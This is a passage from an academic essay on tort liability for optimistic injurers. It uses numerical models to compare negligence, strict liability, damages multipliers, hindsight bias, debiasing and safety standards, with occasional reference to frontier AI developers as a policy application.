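Under strict liability, care falls gradually as optimism increases. Under negligence, care stays at 9 until λ falls below a quarter, then drops to less than 4. Showing that this kind of optimism defeats negligence would therefore require evidence that injurers underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four.

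The exact factor depends on how care reduces risk. If p(x) = e^(−x), for example, an injurer needs to perceive about 37% of the risk to take due care. An injurer can underestimate the risk somewhat and still comply, because complying means it doesn't have to pay for the expected harm that remains under due care, p(x*)h. If the safety test brought the accident probability down to almost zero, an injurer would expect the test to save about λ × $15 million under either rule, and negligence would have hardly any advantage.

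Two features of real lawsuits also shrink the margin. First, a careless injurer may not be sued. If it faces suit only with probability q, the condition becomes qλ ≥ 1/4, so an injurer that sees half the risk and expects half its victims to sue is only just willing to comply. Second, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski 1995) notes that a plaintiff in an American negligence suit must prove that the breach of duty caused the damage. If a court excuses the firm that skipped the test from paying for accidents that would have happened anyway, the firm owes money only for the five percentage points of risk that the test would have removed. It then needs a λ of at least 0.6 to run the test, just as under strict liability. Courts often can't tell which accidents due care would have prevented, so how much of negligence's advantage over strict liability remains will vary with the kind of accident.

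### Other kinds of optimism under negligence

Teitelbaum gets a similar result for injurers who distrust their own estimates. In his model, an injurer fails to take due care only if ambiguity is high and the injurer is optimistic. In one numerical example, due care costs 4, but such an injurer estimates its benefit at 3.42 and so takes less than due care.

Pessimism does more to increase care under negligence than under strict liability. With a fixed loss of 25 and ambiguity of δ = 0.84, optimists and pessimists alike choose a care level of 1 under strict liability, when they should choose 4. Under negligence, the complete optimist still chooses 1, but an injurer with α as low as 0.05 chooses 4. This is because care cannot reduce the δα part of the injurer's decision weight under strict liability, whereas complying with the negligence standard removes all liability, and so removes that part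 too.

Teitelbaum adds that where optimism prevails, negligence and strict liability may do equally badly. This can happen because an injurer that has decided to take less than due care is in effect under strict liability, as the bottom rows of the table above show.

Negligence does not improve the care of an injurer that underestimates the risk by a constant amount. With h = 100, the injurer's care is 9 under both rules if the error is at most 10 percentage points, and 4 under both if the error is 20 points.

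Negligence more easily corrects injurers that would take too much care under strict liability, because they gain nothing by exceeding the standard. The injurer that ignores probabilities below 1/8 takes the right care of 2 under negligence, rather than the 2.83 it took under strict liability. The injurer that wrongly thinks enough care would prevent every accident takes the right care of 5 rather than 7. This requires a standard clear enough that the injurer knows when it has met it.

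### What the injurer expects the court to believe

So far the injurer has known that due care is 9, even though its own estimate of the risk implies a lower figure. Posner shows that if the injurer instead expects the court to share its error, the two rules produce the same care. An injurer with λ = 0.25 calculates that the best level of care is 4, expects the court to require the same, and takes 4. Even the mild optimist with λ = 0.64, which complied easily before, now takes only 7.

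Optimistic firms may well expect a court to estimate risk as they do, since they don't see their own estimates as optimistic. A firm that sincerely puts a risk at 5% will tend to think a competent court with the same evidence would also put it at about 5%. If the court instead applies the true figure of 20%, the firm finds out only when it loses the case, after the accident.

The advantage of negligence is therefore most secure when injurers know the standard in advance and don't have to work it out from the risk. Bigus and Georgiou, in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, assume such a rule in their basic model and compare it to a speed limit, which drivers know even if they think it is far too low.

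The court also needs its own estimate of the risk. American judges and legal scholars often describe due care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of injury multiplied by the loss. The court may be able to take that probability from accident records for cars or bridges, but for a new technology such as frontier AI, the best available figures may come from the industry's own tests and experts.

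Suppose the industry perceives a quarter of the risk and the court adopts its estimate. The court sets due care at 4, firms take that much care, and the accident probability is 20% instead of 10%. Firms take no more care than they would under strict liability, but the victims bear the losses, and the firms never pay the damages that might have corrected their estimate. Under strict liability, a firm that expected to pay for an accident in 5% of its runs would find itself paying in 20%.

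Corporate law sometimes deliberately defers to the defendant's own judgment. Jolls (2007), in *Behavioral Law and Economics*, describes the American *business judgment rule*, under which directors who inform themselves and rationally believe that a decision serves the company have generally done their duty. The rule concerns duties to the company, not to accident victims. But if courts reviewed safety decisions in the same way, negligence would lose most of its ability to counter injurers' optimism. Jolls reports that the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski defends the rule on the ground that courts looking back at a bad outcome tend to overestimate how likely it was.

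### Hindsight bias in courts

This tendency is called *hindsight bias*. In one experiment that Jolls describes, neuropsychologists read a list of symptoms and estimated the probability of three possible diagnoses. Those who didn't know the actual diagnosis gave average estimates of 37%, 26% and 37%. Those who knew it gave it a much higher probability, even though they were told to state what they would have thought without knowing.

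Kamin and Rachlinski tested for the bias in a negligence case. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could employ an operator through the winter, for $100,000 a year, to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the annual probability of a preventable flood was above 10%.

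One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to have an operator. The other two groups heard nearly identical testimony as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. For one of these two groups, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked jurors to think of other ways events could have turned out.

| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
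|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most of the mock jurors thus faulted a decision that three-quarters of the planners would have made. The trial groups also thought the flood more probable than the planners did, and the warning made no detectable difference.

The participants were students who decided alone rather than deliberating as a jury would, and nobody instructed them on the burden of proof. The experiment also had no true flood probability to compare the answers with, so it shows that estimates made in foresight and hindsight differ, but not which are closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski mention the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet. If that were the main cause, the planners would be too optimistic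 and the jurors might be roughly right.

Later work suggests that the effect is not limited to students. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review, lists negligence as one of five areas of law that the bias affects. There is less evidence on professional judges, and it is less consistent, but *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found the bias experimentally in judges' negligence decisions in a criminal case. Bigus and Georgiou read the literature as showing that judges are less prone to the bias than jurors but not immune, and that it grows with the severity of the outcome. If so, it should be strongest after catastrophes. The bias may also be easier to reduce than Kamin and Rachlinski found. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports promising results from an instruction to jurors.

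Raising an estimate of risk after an accident can be correct. Suppose the evidence beforehand made it equally likely that a new product's accident probability was 5% or 20%, for an average of 12.5%. After one accident in one use, 20% is four times as likely as 5%, and the best estimate rises to 17%. A court can sensibly believe the 17% estimate, but negligence depends on what the defendant should have known before the accident, when the best estimate was 12.5%. Jolls and colleagues discuss a proposal to judge defendants by the later information instead, and note that this may work badly if defendants couldn't have obtained that information in time.

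### Whether hindsight bias offsets optimism

If injurers underestimate risks and courts overestimate them, the two errors might cancel out. Jolls and colleagues doubt this, because hindsight bias seems to affect juries generally, while they expect optimism to be a much smaller factor in firms. They argue that a firm that makes systematic errors will be at a competitive disadvantage. This argument is less convincing for rare accidents, since a firm that skips a precaution may have lower costs than its rivals for years before an accident happens.

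A court's hindsight bias doesn't simply cancel a firm's optimism. Bigus and Georgiou model hindsight bias as a judge who underestimates the injurer's care by an amount Δ, so the injurer has to take x* + Δ to escape liability, where x* is the efficient level of care. They assume that the injurer knows the size of the bias and judges the accident risk accurately. In their model, a mild bias leads the injurer to take too much care. Under a strong bias, the injurer stops trying to avoid liability and takes the efficient level of care, as it would under strict liability.

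Adding a proportional optimist to this model, with h = 100, gives the following levels of care. The right level is always 9.

| Perceived share λ | No hindsight bias | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.64 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.36 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hindsight bias doesn't improve care in any of these cases. Optimists who would have complied without the bias either take too much care or give up on the standard and take too little, and extreme optimists ignore the standard with or without the bias. Bigus and Georgiou suggest tightening the standard until injurers stop trying to meet it, at least where courts can't award punitive damages. That works for accurate injurers, but it would cut the care of an optimist with λ = 0.25 from 9 to 4.

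Optimism and hindsight bias can cancel if the injurer expects the court to share its optimism but also to show some hindsight bias after an accident. An injurer with λ = 0.64 would then expect a standard of 7 plus Δ, and a Δ of 2 would bring it to 9. The errors can also cancel if the court borrows an optimistic estimate from the industry and hindsight then raises it. But the two errors need not be the same size, and an injurer that doesn't foresee the hindsight bias won't adjust its care to it.

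Jolls and colleagues propose reducing hindsight bias by requiring stronger proof of negligence. This too has a drawback when injurers are optimistic, because careless injurers would also win more cases. That lowers q in the condition qλ ≥ 1/4, so some optimists who would have complied no longer do. For cases where either of two choices could have caused harm, they also propose hiding from jurors which one the defendant made until the jurors have decided whether each would have been negligent. That removes the bias without making negligence harder to prove.

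### Optimism and the activity level

A negligence rule may lead an optimistic injurer to take due care, but it doesn't make the injurer pay for accidents that happen despite that care. Posner finds that sufficiently optimistic injurers do too much of the activity under both negligence and strict liability.

With h = 100, each run of the activity costs society 19 if the injurer takes due care. Under negligence, an injurer that complies counts only the 9 it spends on care, whether its estimate of the risk is optimistic or accurate. Under strict liability, a proportional optimist counts 20√λ − 1, which is 15 at λ = 0.64 and 9 at λ = 0.25. The mild optimist (λ = 0.64) therefore runs the activity too often under both rules, and more often under negligence.

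To compare the two rules overall, suppose the injurer can choose among 40 possible runs, whose value to it ranges evenly from 0 to 40. The last two columns give the total value of the runs it chooses, minus their true social cost.

| Perceived share λ | Apparent cost of a run, strict liability | Apparent cost of a run, negligence | Net social benefit, strict liability | Net social benefit, negligence |
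|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 221 | 171 |
| 0.64 | 15 | 9 | 200 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 9 | 171 | 171 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 171 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 3 | −1,092 | −1,092 |

Strict liability does better when optimism is mild (λ above one half), because the injurer takes nearly the right care and still counts most of the cost of accidents. Negligence does better when λ is between a quarter and a half. Below a quarter, the rules are equally bad, and society would be better off without the activity. The crossing point at one half depends on the values assumed for the runs, but given this pattern, proportional optimism alone doesn't justify a switch to negligence.

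For an injurer that underestimates the risk by a constant 5 percentage points, negligence is worse than strict liability. Its care is 9 under both rules, but it expects a run to cost 14 under strict liability and only 9 under negligence.

The difference matters most when the injurer is deciding whether to undertake an activity at all. Suppose a run is worth at most 12 to the injurer. Since a run costs society at least 19, the activity shouldn't take place. Under strict liability, an injurer that perceives half the risk thinks a run costs 13.1 and doesn't undertake it. Under negligence, it goes ahead, takes exactly the care the court requires, and owes nothing for any accidents that follow.

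## Correcting optimism within liability law

A negligence rule often leads a proportional optimist to take the right amount of care, but the optimist still does too much of the activity. Before turning to regulation, a legislator might consider whether changing liability law would solve this problem. The law could change what injurers pay or the standard of care, or try to change what injurers believe.

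### Raising damages above the harm

A *damages multiplier* is a factor by which a court raises damages above the harm done. A proportional optimist expects to pay λp(x) times whatever the court awards, so an award of h/λ brings its expected liability to

λp(x) · (h/λ) = p(x)h

If damages are raised from h to h/λ, an injurer that perceives only a fraction λ of its expected liability expects to pay p(x)h, which is the true expected harm. The higher damages offset its optimism at every level of care x, so it takes the right care. It also counts the full cost of accidents when it decides how much of the activity to undertake, which it does not do under negligence or a mandated precaution. With p(x) = 1/(1 + x), h = 100 and λ = 0.25, an injurer that faces damages of 400 takes care of 9 instead of 4. It expects each run of its activity to cost 19, which is the true social cost.

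The remedy works only if the injurer can pay h/λ, from its own assets or through insurance. A firm that perceives a tenth of the risk of a $10 billion accident would have to be able to pay $100 billion. No award is large enough to motivate precaution by an injurer that has never thought of the danger, since its λ is zero.

The court also can't observe λ. This table shows each firm's care, with the social cost in brackets, when the court applies the same damages to firms that differ in their optimism.

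| Perceived share λ | Damages of 100 | Damages of 200 | Damages of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (19) | 13.1 (20.2) | 19 (24) |
| 0.64 | 7 (19.5) | 10.3 (19.2) | 15 (21.3) |
| 0.25 | 4 (24) | 6.1 (20.2) | 9 (19) |

Quadruple damages correct the care level of the firm with λ = 0.25, but they raise an accurate firm's care level to 19, at a social cost of 24. Leaving the optimistic firm uncorrected has the same social cost. The accurate firm would also expect a run to cost it 39, so it would give up many worthwhile runs.

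A court that doesn't know each firm's λ can still reduce social cost by raising damages above 100, but it needs to know roughly how optimism is spread across the industry. Suppose half the firms are accurate and half have λ = 0.25. Ordinary damages and quadruple damages both give an average social cost per run of 21.5. Double damages give 20.2, the lowest that any single multiplier can achieve.

A court could infer λ from the firm's conduct only if it could rule out other explanations for the firm's level of care. If the court knows p(x) and observes a care level of 4, it can calculate that a proportional optimist would need a λ of 0.25 to choose that level. But a judgment-proof firm, or one that expected to conceal the accident, might also have chosen 4. And a court that knows this much about care and risk could simply apply a negligence standard.

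Liability law could also combine negligence with a damages multiplier. With a multiplier of m, an injurer in this example takes due care if λ is at least 1/(4m), so quadruple damages lower the cut-off from a quarter to a sixteenth. Firms that judge the risk accurately don't overreact, because they take due care of 9 and owe nothing. A multiplier seems to work better with negligence than with strict liability, at least where activity levels matter little and the standard of care is clear.

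Multiplying damages does make a bad standard more harmful. Suppose a court with strong hindsight bias in effect requires a firm to spend 21 on care. Under ordinary damages, a firm that judges its risk accurately finds it cheaper to ignore this standard and spends 9, the right amount. Under quadruple damages, being negligent would cost it 39 in care and expected damages, so it spends 21 on care instead.

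All of this assumes proportional optimism. An injurer that underestimates the risk by a constant five percentage points already chooses a care level of 9 under strict liability, and double damages would raise that level to 13.1.

### Adjusting damages for ambiguity

Teitelbaum's injurers, who distrust their own probability estimates, need a more complicated correction. They give an accident the weight δα + (1 − δ)p(x), where δ measures ambiguity and α measures pessimism. For the expected payment to equal the true expected harm, damages have to differ from h by

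h · δ(p(x) − α) / [δα + (1 − δ)p(x)]

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on p(x) − α. A court should increase damages if the injurer is an optimist, with α below the true probability, and reduce them if the injurer is a pessimist.

In the earlier case with a loss of 25 and δ = 0.84, a complete optimist and a complete pessimist both choose care of 1 when they should choose 4. The formula sets the optimist's damages at about 156 regardless of its care, and the pessimist's at about 13.6 for care of 1 and 5.7 for care of 4. Both then choose care of 4. The pessimist takes more care even though its damages are below the loss, because they fall as care rises. A flat award of 156 would also raise the pessimist's care to 4, but the pessimist would expect each run to cost about 140, when the true cost is 9, and would probably give up the activity.

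One can object that no court could do this, because besides the harm it would need to know the accident probability, the injurer's care and two facts about the injurer's state of mind. A defender could reply that juries already judge a defendant's state of mind when they set punitive damages, and that a rough adjustment in the right direction may be better than none. But a court would struggle to tell which direction is right, because the optimist and the pessimist in this example behave identically, even though correcting one takes six times the ordinary damages and correcting the other takes less than a quarter of them.

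The adjustment may also seem unfair, since two firms that took the same care and caused the same harm would pay different amounts because of what they believed. The law accepts such differences elsewhere, but it usually reserves its heaviest awards for defendants who knew they were endangering people, and a sincere optimist didn't know. Franzoni points out that victims who think the risk is high may still see an optimist's low level of care as recklessness or indifference. The pessimist's victim would receive 5.7 for a loss of 25, and the state would have to make up the rest.

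### When damages should fall

In Posner's threshold model, an injurer may take too much care in order to push the risk below the level it ignores. Courts can correct this by reducing damages. In the earlier example, with a harm of 4 and a threshold of 1/8, the injurer takes care of 2.83 when it should take 2. If the court awards slightly less than 3.35, the injurer finds it cheaper to accept the risk than to push it below the threshold. Its care drops to about 1.89, and the social cost falls from 3.33 to 3.01.

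Higher damages would not change the level of care, because the injurer believes it has eliminated the risk and expects to pay nothing, whatever the award. The same is true when a threshold leads to too little care. An injurer that ignores all probabilities below one half stops at a care level of 1.41, and would stop there even if the court awarded a hundred times the harm.

Damages should also fall, as far as care is concerned, for the precaution-optimist who wrongly thinks that enough care would prevent every accident. The general rule for getting care right under strict liability is to multiply the harm by the ratio of the true slope to the perceived slope at the optimal level of care:

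D = h · p′(x*) / p̂′(x*)

For a proportional optimist, this gives h/λ. For the precaution-optimist in the earlier example, who took care of 7 instead of 5, the ratio is 0.36/0.64, so damages should fall from 100 to about 56. But this cut would lower the injurer's estimate of the cost of a run from 15 to 11, when the true cost is 51. That is a far bigger error than two units of unnecessary care, so a court that considered activity as well as care would probably leave the damages unchanged.

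### When neither party is mistaken

Franzoni also arrives at damages above the harm, but from a model in which nobody makes a mistake. The injurer puts the accident probability at p_I(x) and the victim puts it at p_V(x), both reasonably, and the model contains no true probability to compare these beliefs with. Franzoni therefore looks for the rules that the two parties would choose if they could decide together. Under strict liability with damages of D, these minimise

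x + p_I(x)D + p_V(x)(h − D)

The first two terms are the injurer's costs as the injurer sees them. The last is the victim's uncompensated loss as the victim sees it, and it is negative if damages exceed the harm.

Suppose the injurer thinks an accident less likely than the victim does. A promise to pay the victim one more dollar after an accident then costs the injurer less than it is worth to the victim, so the two would agree to raise damages above h. They stop when

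p_V(x) − p_I(x) = |p_V′(x)| · (dx/dD) · (D − h)

The left side is the gain from promising one more dollar, and the right side is a loss that grows with the award. Higher damages lead the injurer to take more care, which makes accidents rarer. This hurts a victim who receives more than the harm, because such a victim gains from each accident.

For example, let the victim believe that p(x) = 1/(1 + x) and the injurer believe that the probability is three-quarters of that, with h = 100:

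| Rule | Care | Injurer's cost as it sees it | Victim's cost as the victim sees it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 9 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Strict liability, damages of 100 | 7.7 | 16.3 | 0 | 16.3 |
| Strict liability, damages of 200 | 11.2 | 23.5 | −8.2 | 15.3 |

Damages of 200 are optimal here, whereas a court correcting a mistake of the same size would award only 133. If the injurer perceived half the victim's probability or less, this example would have no optimal award, because the pair would always prefer a larger one. Franzoni excludes such cases by assuming, among other things, that care becomes increasingly expensive.

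In the first row, the standard of care follows the victim's beliefs, because under negligence the victim bears the losses that occur even when the injurer meets the standard. Franzoni finds that strict liability is better whenever, at the level of care negligence would produce, the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victim does. Negligence is better when, at the level of care strict liability would produce, the injurer thinks harm is more likely than the victim does.

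Teitelbaum instead thinks negligence may be the better rule for optimists, because he treats their optimism as a distortion and negligence takes the choice of standard away from them. In Franzoni's model, an optimist is a good party to bear the loss because it minds bearing it less. If the victim's estimate is correct, the true social cost is 19 under negligence, 19.2 under strict liability with damages of 100, and 19.4 with damages of 200. This reverses the ranking, so a legislator must decide whether the injurer's optimism is an error or a reasonable view before using either result.

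A further difficulty is that higher damages may not benefit both parties when the victims are strangers. By the parties' own estimates, raising damages from 100 to 200 costs the injurer 7.2 and is worth 8.2 to the victim, so both gain only if the victim pays the injurer between 7.2 and 8.2. In a competitive market, consumers make this payment through the price of the product, which is why Franzoni extends his results to products. He suggests that strict liability with damages above the harm would suit new products in fields such as AI, where consumers might reasonably be sceptical. But a bystander who has no dealings with the developer pays it nothing, so higher damages would leave the developer worse off by its own estimate.

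People with different beliefs can also agree to something that is only a bet. Two litigants who each expect to win may both prefer a trial to a settlement, though they can't both be right. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues proposed a *No Betting* test for such cases in 2014. A change passes if each party expects to gain under its own beliefs and there is also some single belief under which both would expect to gain.

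Franzoni shows that a switch from negligence to strict liability with ordinary damages passes the test, because if the injurer's belief were correct, both parties would want the level of care to follow it. Raising damages above the harm is harder to justify, because it passes only if some belief makes the extra care worth its cost. Franzoni uses the most favourable belief, that an accident is certain at the lower level of care. In the example, the extra care costs 3.6 and would prevent about 92 of expected harm under that belief, so double damages pass easily.

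Neither party holds such a belief, however. The victim thinks the extra care prevents 3.4 of harm, and the injurer thinks it prevents 2.5. Double damages would fail a test that allowed only these two beliefs and those in between. The case for making the optimist bear the loss is therefore stronger than the case for charging it more than the harm.

Either way, someone has to find out what both sides believe, and Franzoni assumes that lawmakers can. But a firm would have a reason to sound more worried than it is, because it pays more the more optimistic it seems.

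### Forgiving optimistic errors

Parisi and Luppi propose nearly the opposite, that courts might do better to forgive errors caused by optimism. In their example, a driver and a pedestrian can both help to prevent an accident. Both know how optimistic other people are on average but don't notice their own optimism. They judge what due care requires by their own estimates of the risk, so they fall short of an unbiased standard while believing that they comply.

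Suppose a court applies the unbiased standard under simple negligence, with no defence based on the victim's own carelessness. The overoptimistic driver fails to meet the standard. The pedestrian expects this, counts on full compensation, and so has no reason to be careful. If the court instead requires only the care that a person of average optimism would take, the driver meets the standard and owes nothing. The pedestrian then bears the loss and so watches for cars. Lowering the standard has no effect under strict liability, because the driver pays regardless of the care taken.

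These are some of the results in Parisi and Luppi's numerical example:

| Rule | Driver's care | Driver's activity | Pedestrian's care | Pedestrian's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 0.045 | 0.35 | 0.045 | 0.35 |
| Negligence, unbiased standard | 0.0625 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negligence, optimism forgiven | 0.039 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.32 |
| Comparative negligence, unbiased standard | 0.039 | 1 | 0.039 | 1 |

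Forgiveness brings the pedestrian's behavior close to the optimum and leads the pedestrian to compensate slightly for the driver's shortfall. But it reduces the driver's care by more than a third and leaves the driver's activity at almost three times the optimal level.

A simpler example shows when this trade is worthwhile. Suppose an optimistic driver takes only partial care. The chance of an accident that does 100 of harm is 12% if the pedestrian is careless and 6% if the pedestrian spends 2 on being careful. Under the unbiased standard, the pedestrian expects compensation and spends nothing, so society's expected loss is 12. If the standard forgives the driver's partial care, the pedestrian spends the 2, and society's expected loss, including that spending, is 8.

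But suppose the driver knows exactly what the law requires, as with a speed limit, and that full care would cost another 2 and reduce the probability to 3%. A driver who perceives half the risk would comply, because the damages they expect to avoid are worth at least 3. The pedestrian would then bear any loss and be careful too, and the total would be 7. Forgiving the driver would give up that extra care without any benefit. Forgiveness is therefore best suited to standards that injurers can't know in advance.

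In *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors*, Luppi and Parisi (2016) develop a formal model and again conclude that forgiving optimism may often be the most effective way to correct it. They also compare contributory negligence, under which a victim who took too little care recovers nothing, with comparative negligence, under which the court divides the loss between the parties when both are at fault. Standard theory treats the two rules as equivalent because parties who judge risk accurately both take due care, so the court never has a loss to divide.

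Optimists fall short of due care, so the choice between contributory and comparative negligence matters, and Luppi and Parisi find that comparative negligence is better. The assumptions in their earlier essay suggest why. A driver who expects pedestrians to be careless would expect to pay nothing under contributory negligence, however he drives. Under comparative negligence, he would still expect to pay a share, and so would the pedestrian.

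For harm to strangers, forgiveness can help only if the strangers can protect themselves and know they need to. A homeowner, for example, can do little to protect a house from a falling plane. In the one-sided example with h = 100, lowering due care from 9 to 4, the level an injurer with λ = 0.25 thinks sufficient, would raise the social cost from 19 to 24, and victims could not offset the increase by taking more care. The argument for forgiveness is stronger when victims can take precautions, as when a hospital can keep offline backups in case somebody uses an AI model to attack its network. Even then, comparative negligence gives the hospital a reason to keep the backups without lowering the standard for the developer.

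Parisi and Luppi tie the forgiving standard to average optimism so that injurers can't gain by pretending to be optimistic. This works when the injurers are millions of drivers, but in an industry with only a handful of firms, each firm's professed beliefs would move the average.

### Changing the belief itself

A damages multiplier compensates for an optimist's mistaken belief without correcting it. In *Debiasing through Law*, Jolls and Sunstein (2005) argue that the law should more often try to correct such beliefs. They call this *debiasing* and contrast it with *insulating*, in which rules accept people's errors and limit the damage, for example by banning a product that consumers think is safer than it is. They don't count rewards and penalties as debiasing, because these give people a reason to try harder but don't change how they perceive a risk.

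Even a partial correction can be valuable. Consider a proportional optimist with λ = 0.16, again with h = 100. Under strict liability it takes care of 3, at a social cost of 28. If good information moves its estimate halfway to the truth, so that λ becomes 0.58, its care rises to 6.6 and the social cost falls to 19.7. It would also now comply under negligence, which it wouldn't have done before. The multiplier needed to correct its error falls from 6.25 to 1.7. The same information wouldn't change the behaviour of a firm that was already accurate, whereas a multiplier would make that firm take too much care.

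People's optimistic estimates of their own risk are hard to correct. Telling them the average risk is not enough if they think they are safer than average. Parisi and Luppi cite a study of homeowners in an area with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. The researchers told the homeowners that 73% of homes in their community had high levels, but they put the chance for their own homes at 54%. Jolls and Sunstein report that, in a series of experiments, asking people to consider risk factors, or reasons why things might go wrong, also failed to reduce their optimism.

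They are more hopeful about concrete cases. Smokers who know of particular people harmed by smoking are more likely to believe that it will harm them too, so the law might require a manufacturer to print a true account of an injury instead of a general warning. The account would use the availability heuristic to counter optimism. But it may make optimistic people overestimate the risk, and it can distort the beliefs of people who had judged the risk correctly.

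A vivid story also has to change an injurer's belief about how much a precaution would help. A story that only makes accidents seem inevitable won't do that, so it is less useful than an account of an accident that a particular test would have caught. Jolls and Sunstein describe a related study, in which women responded more to material about what they could lose by not examining themselves for breast cancer than to material about what they could gain by doing so.

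Most of this evidence concerns consumers and patients. For firms, Jolls and Sunstein suggest outside directors, board members with no close ties to the company. They expect outside directors to be less optimistic than insiders because outsiders' self-esteem depends less on the firm's success and firms are less likely to choose them for their enthusiasm. Groups of like-minded people also tend to become more extreme as they deliberate, and an outsider might interrupt this process. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires many American companies to use outside directors for auditing, though Congress passed it for other reasons.

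Outside directors can correct insiders' optimism only if they are less optimistic themselves and can change the insiders' minds. Jolls and Sunstein say that nobody had rigorously tested the first condition, and they cite evidence that outside directors often have little influence. Outsiders also know less about the business, so they might worsen the estimates of a board that already judged its risks accurately.

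## When mandated precautions do better than liability

Vivid stories and outside directors improve care only if they change what the injurer believes. A rule that requires the precaution could work even if the injurer's beliefs never change. The argument from optimism relies on the premises that an ex ante rule does not depend on the injurer's estimate of the risk (premise 4) and that the rule-maker's estimate is good enough (premise 5). Both premises are partly true. Unless stated otherwise, the optimists in this section are proportional optimists, who perceive a fraction λ of the true accident probability.

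### One standard for firms that differ

In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator knows the distribution of potential harm across firms in an industry but not how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that would be right for a firm posing the average harm. Firms that pose less harm than average then take too much care, and firms that pose more take too little.

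Liability avoids this problem because each firm knows the harm h it would cause and adjusts its care to it. But a firm that may escape suit, or that can't pay in full, expects to pay only q · min{h, y} after an accident, where q is the probability of suit and y is the firm's assets. Shavell shows that regulation does better than liability if expected payments fall far enough below the harm or if firms are similar enough.

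Optimism dilutes liability further. An optimist minimises

x + λp(x) · q · min{h, y}

The share of the risk that a firm perceives (λ) and the probability that it is sued for harm it causes (q) have the same effect on how much care it takes. A firm that perceives half the risk and is always sued takes the same care as one that perceives all of the risk and is sued half the time.

Limited assets work differently, because they stop a firm from responding to any harm greater than y. Let p(x) = 1/(1 + x) again, so that the right level of care is √h − 1, and take two firms with harms of 64 and 144. If each has assets of 64, both take care of 7, although the more dangerous firm should take 11. If they can pay in full but perceive only 64% of the risk, they take 5.4 and 8.6. Both levels are too low, but the more dangerous firm still takes more care. Liability thus keeps some of its informational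 advantage over regulation when firms are optimistic, and loses it when their assets run out. (Optimism is also harder for a legislator to measure, since a balance sheet shows assets but not λ.)

To compare the two tools, suppose that half the firms in an industry pose a harm of 64 and half pose 144, and that all of them can pay and always face suit. With ideal care, the average social cost is 19. The best uniform standard is √104 − 1, or 9.2, because the average harm is 104. Under strict liability the average social cost is

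10(√λ + 1/√λ) − 1

where 10 is the average of √h. The second row below repeats the exercise for an industry whose firms differ more.

| Harms | Ideal care | Ideal average cost | Best uniform standard | Average cost under the standard | Strict liability does better if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 144 | 7 and 11 | 19 | 9.2 | 19.4 | 0.67 |
| 16 and 256 | 3 and 15 | 19 | 10.7 | 22.3 | 0.32 |

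In the more uniform industry, regulation does better than liability once firms miss a third of the risk. In the more varied one, they have to miss about two-thirds. In general, if c is the standard deviation of √h divided by its average, the break-even point is √λ = √(1 + c²) − c. The value of c is 0.2 in the more uniform industry and 0.6 in the more varied one. If only a fraction q of victims sue, the same thresholds apply to qλ. With q = 0.8, for example, firms in the more uniform industry would need a λ of at least 0.84 for strict liability to do better.

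Even if the regulator makes no mistakes, showing that a mandate would do better than liability requires knowing both how optimistic firms are and how much they differ in ways the regulator can't see. If the regulator can sort firms into classes and write a standard for each, less optimism among firms is enough to justify regulating.

Mandated precautions improve on negligence in fewer cases than they improve on strict liability. A court that learns a firm's true harm at trial can set due care for that firm, and an optimistic firm will meet that standard if it knows it in advance and its λ is at least a quarter. Negligence then achieves the ideal 19 in both industries, and the uniform standard does better only for firms with λ below a quarter. But this result depends on each firm knowing in advance what the court will require, which is easier for driving than for a new product.

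### Using a standard and liability together

A state can combine safety regulation with liability. Each firm then takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. Shavell finds that the standard should usually be lower in this case than under regulation alone. Lowering it affects only the safer firms, for which it was too strict, because liability maintains care at the more dangerous ones.

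In his numerical example, firms can cause harms between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires $86 of care. If firms are also liable, have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the standard should fall to $70, and all firms except those with harms below about $13,000 take more care than it requires. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, the standard should be $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance, liability is so diluted that it leads no firm to take more care than the standard requires, so the standard should return to $86.

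Optimism produces the same pattern. These are average social costs for the industry with harms of 64 and 144:

| Perceived share λ | Strict liability alone | Standard alone | Both together | Best standard when using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 7 |
| 0.64 | 19.5 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 9.2 |

At λ = 0.64, the standard alone does better than liability alone, but the best policy is still to keep liability and require a care level of only 7, which is right for the safer firms. Once λ falls below about 0.6, liability no longer makes the dangerous firms take enough care, and the standard has to jump to 9.2.

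In Shavell's extension, where only the regulator knows part of the harm, the best standard also rises the more firms underestimate the harm. Firms plan for this part to be $10,000. If they are correct, the best standard alongside liability is $70. If the true figure is $20,000, the best standard is $81, and if it is zero, there should be no standard. Liability alone still does better than regulation alone in this example, so when firms underestimate the harm, it supports adding a standard to liability rather than replacing liability.

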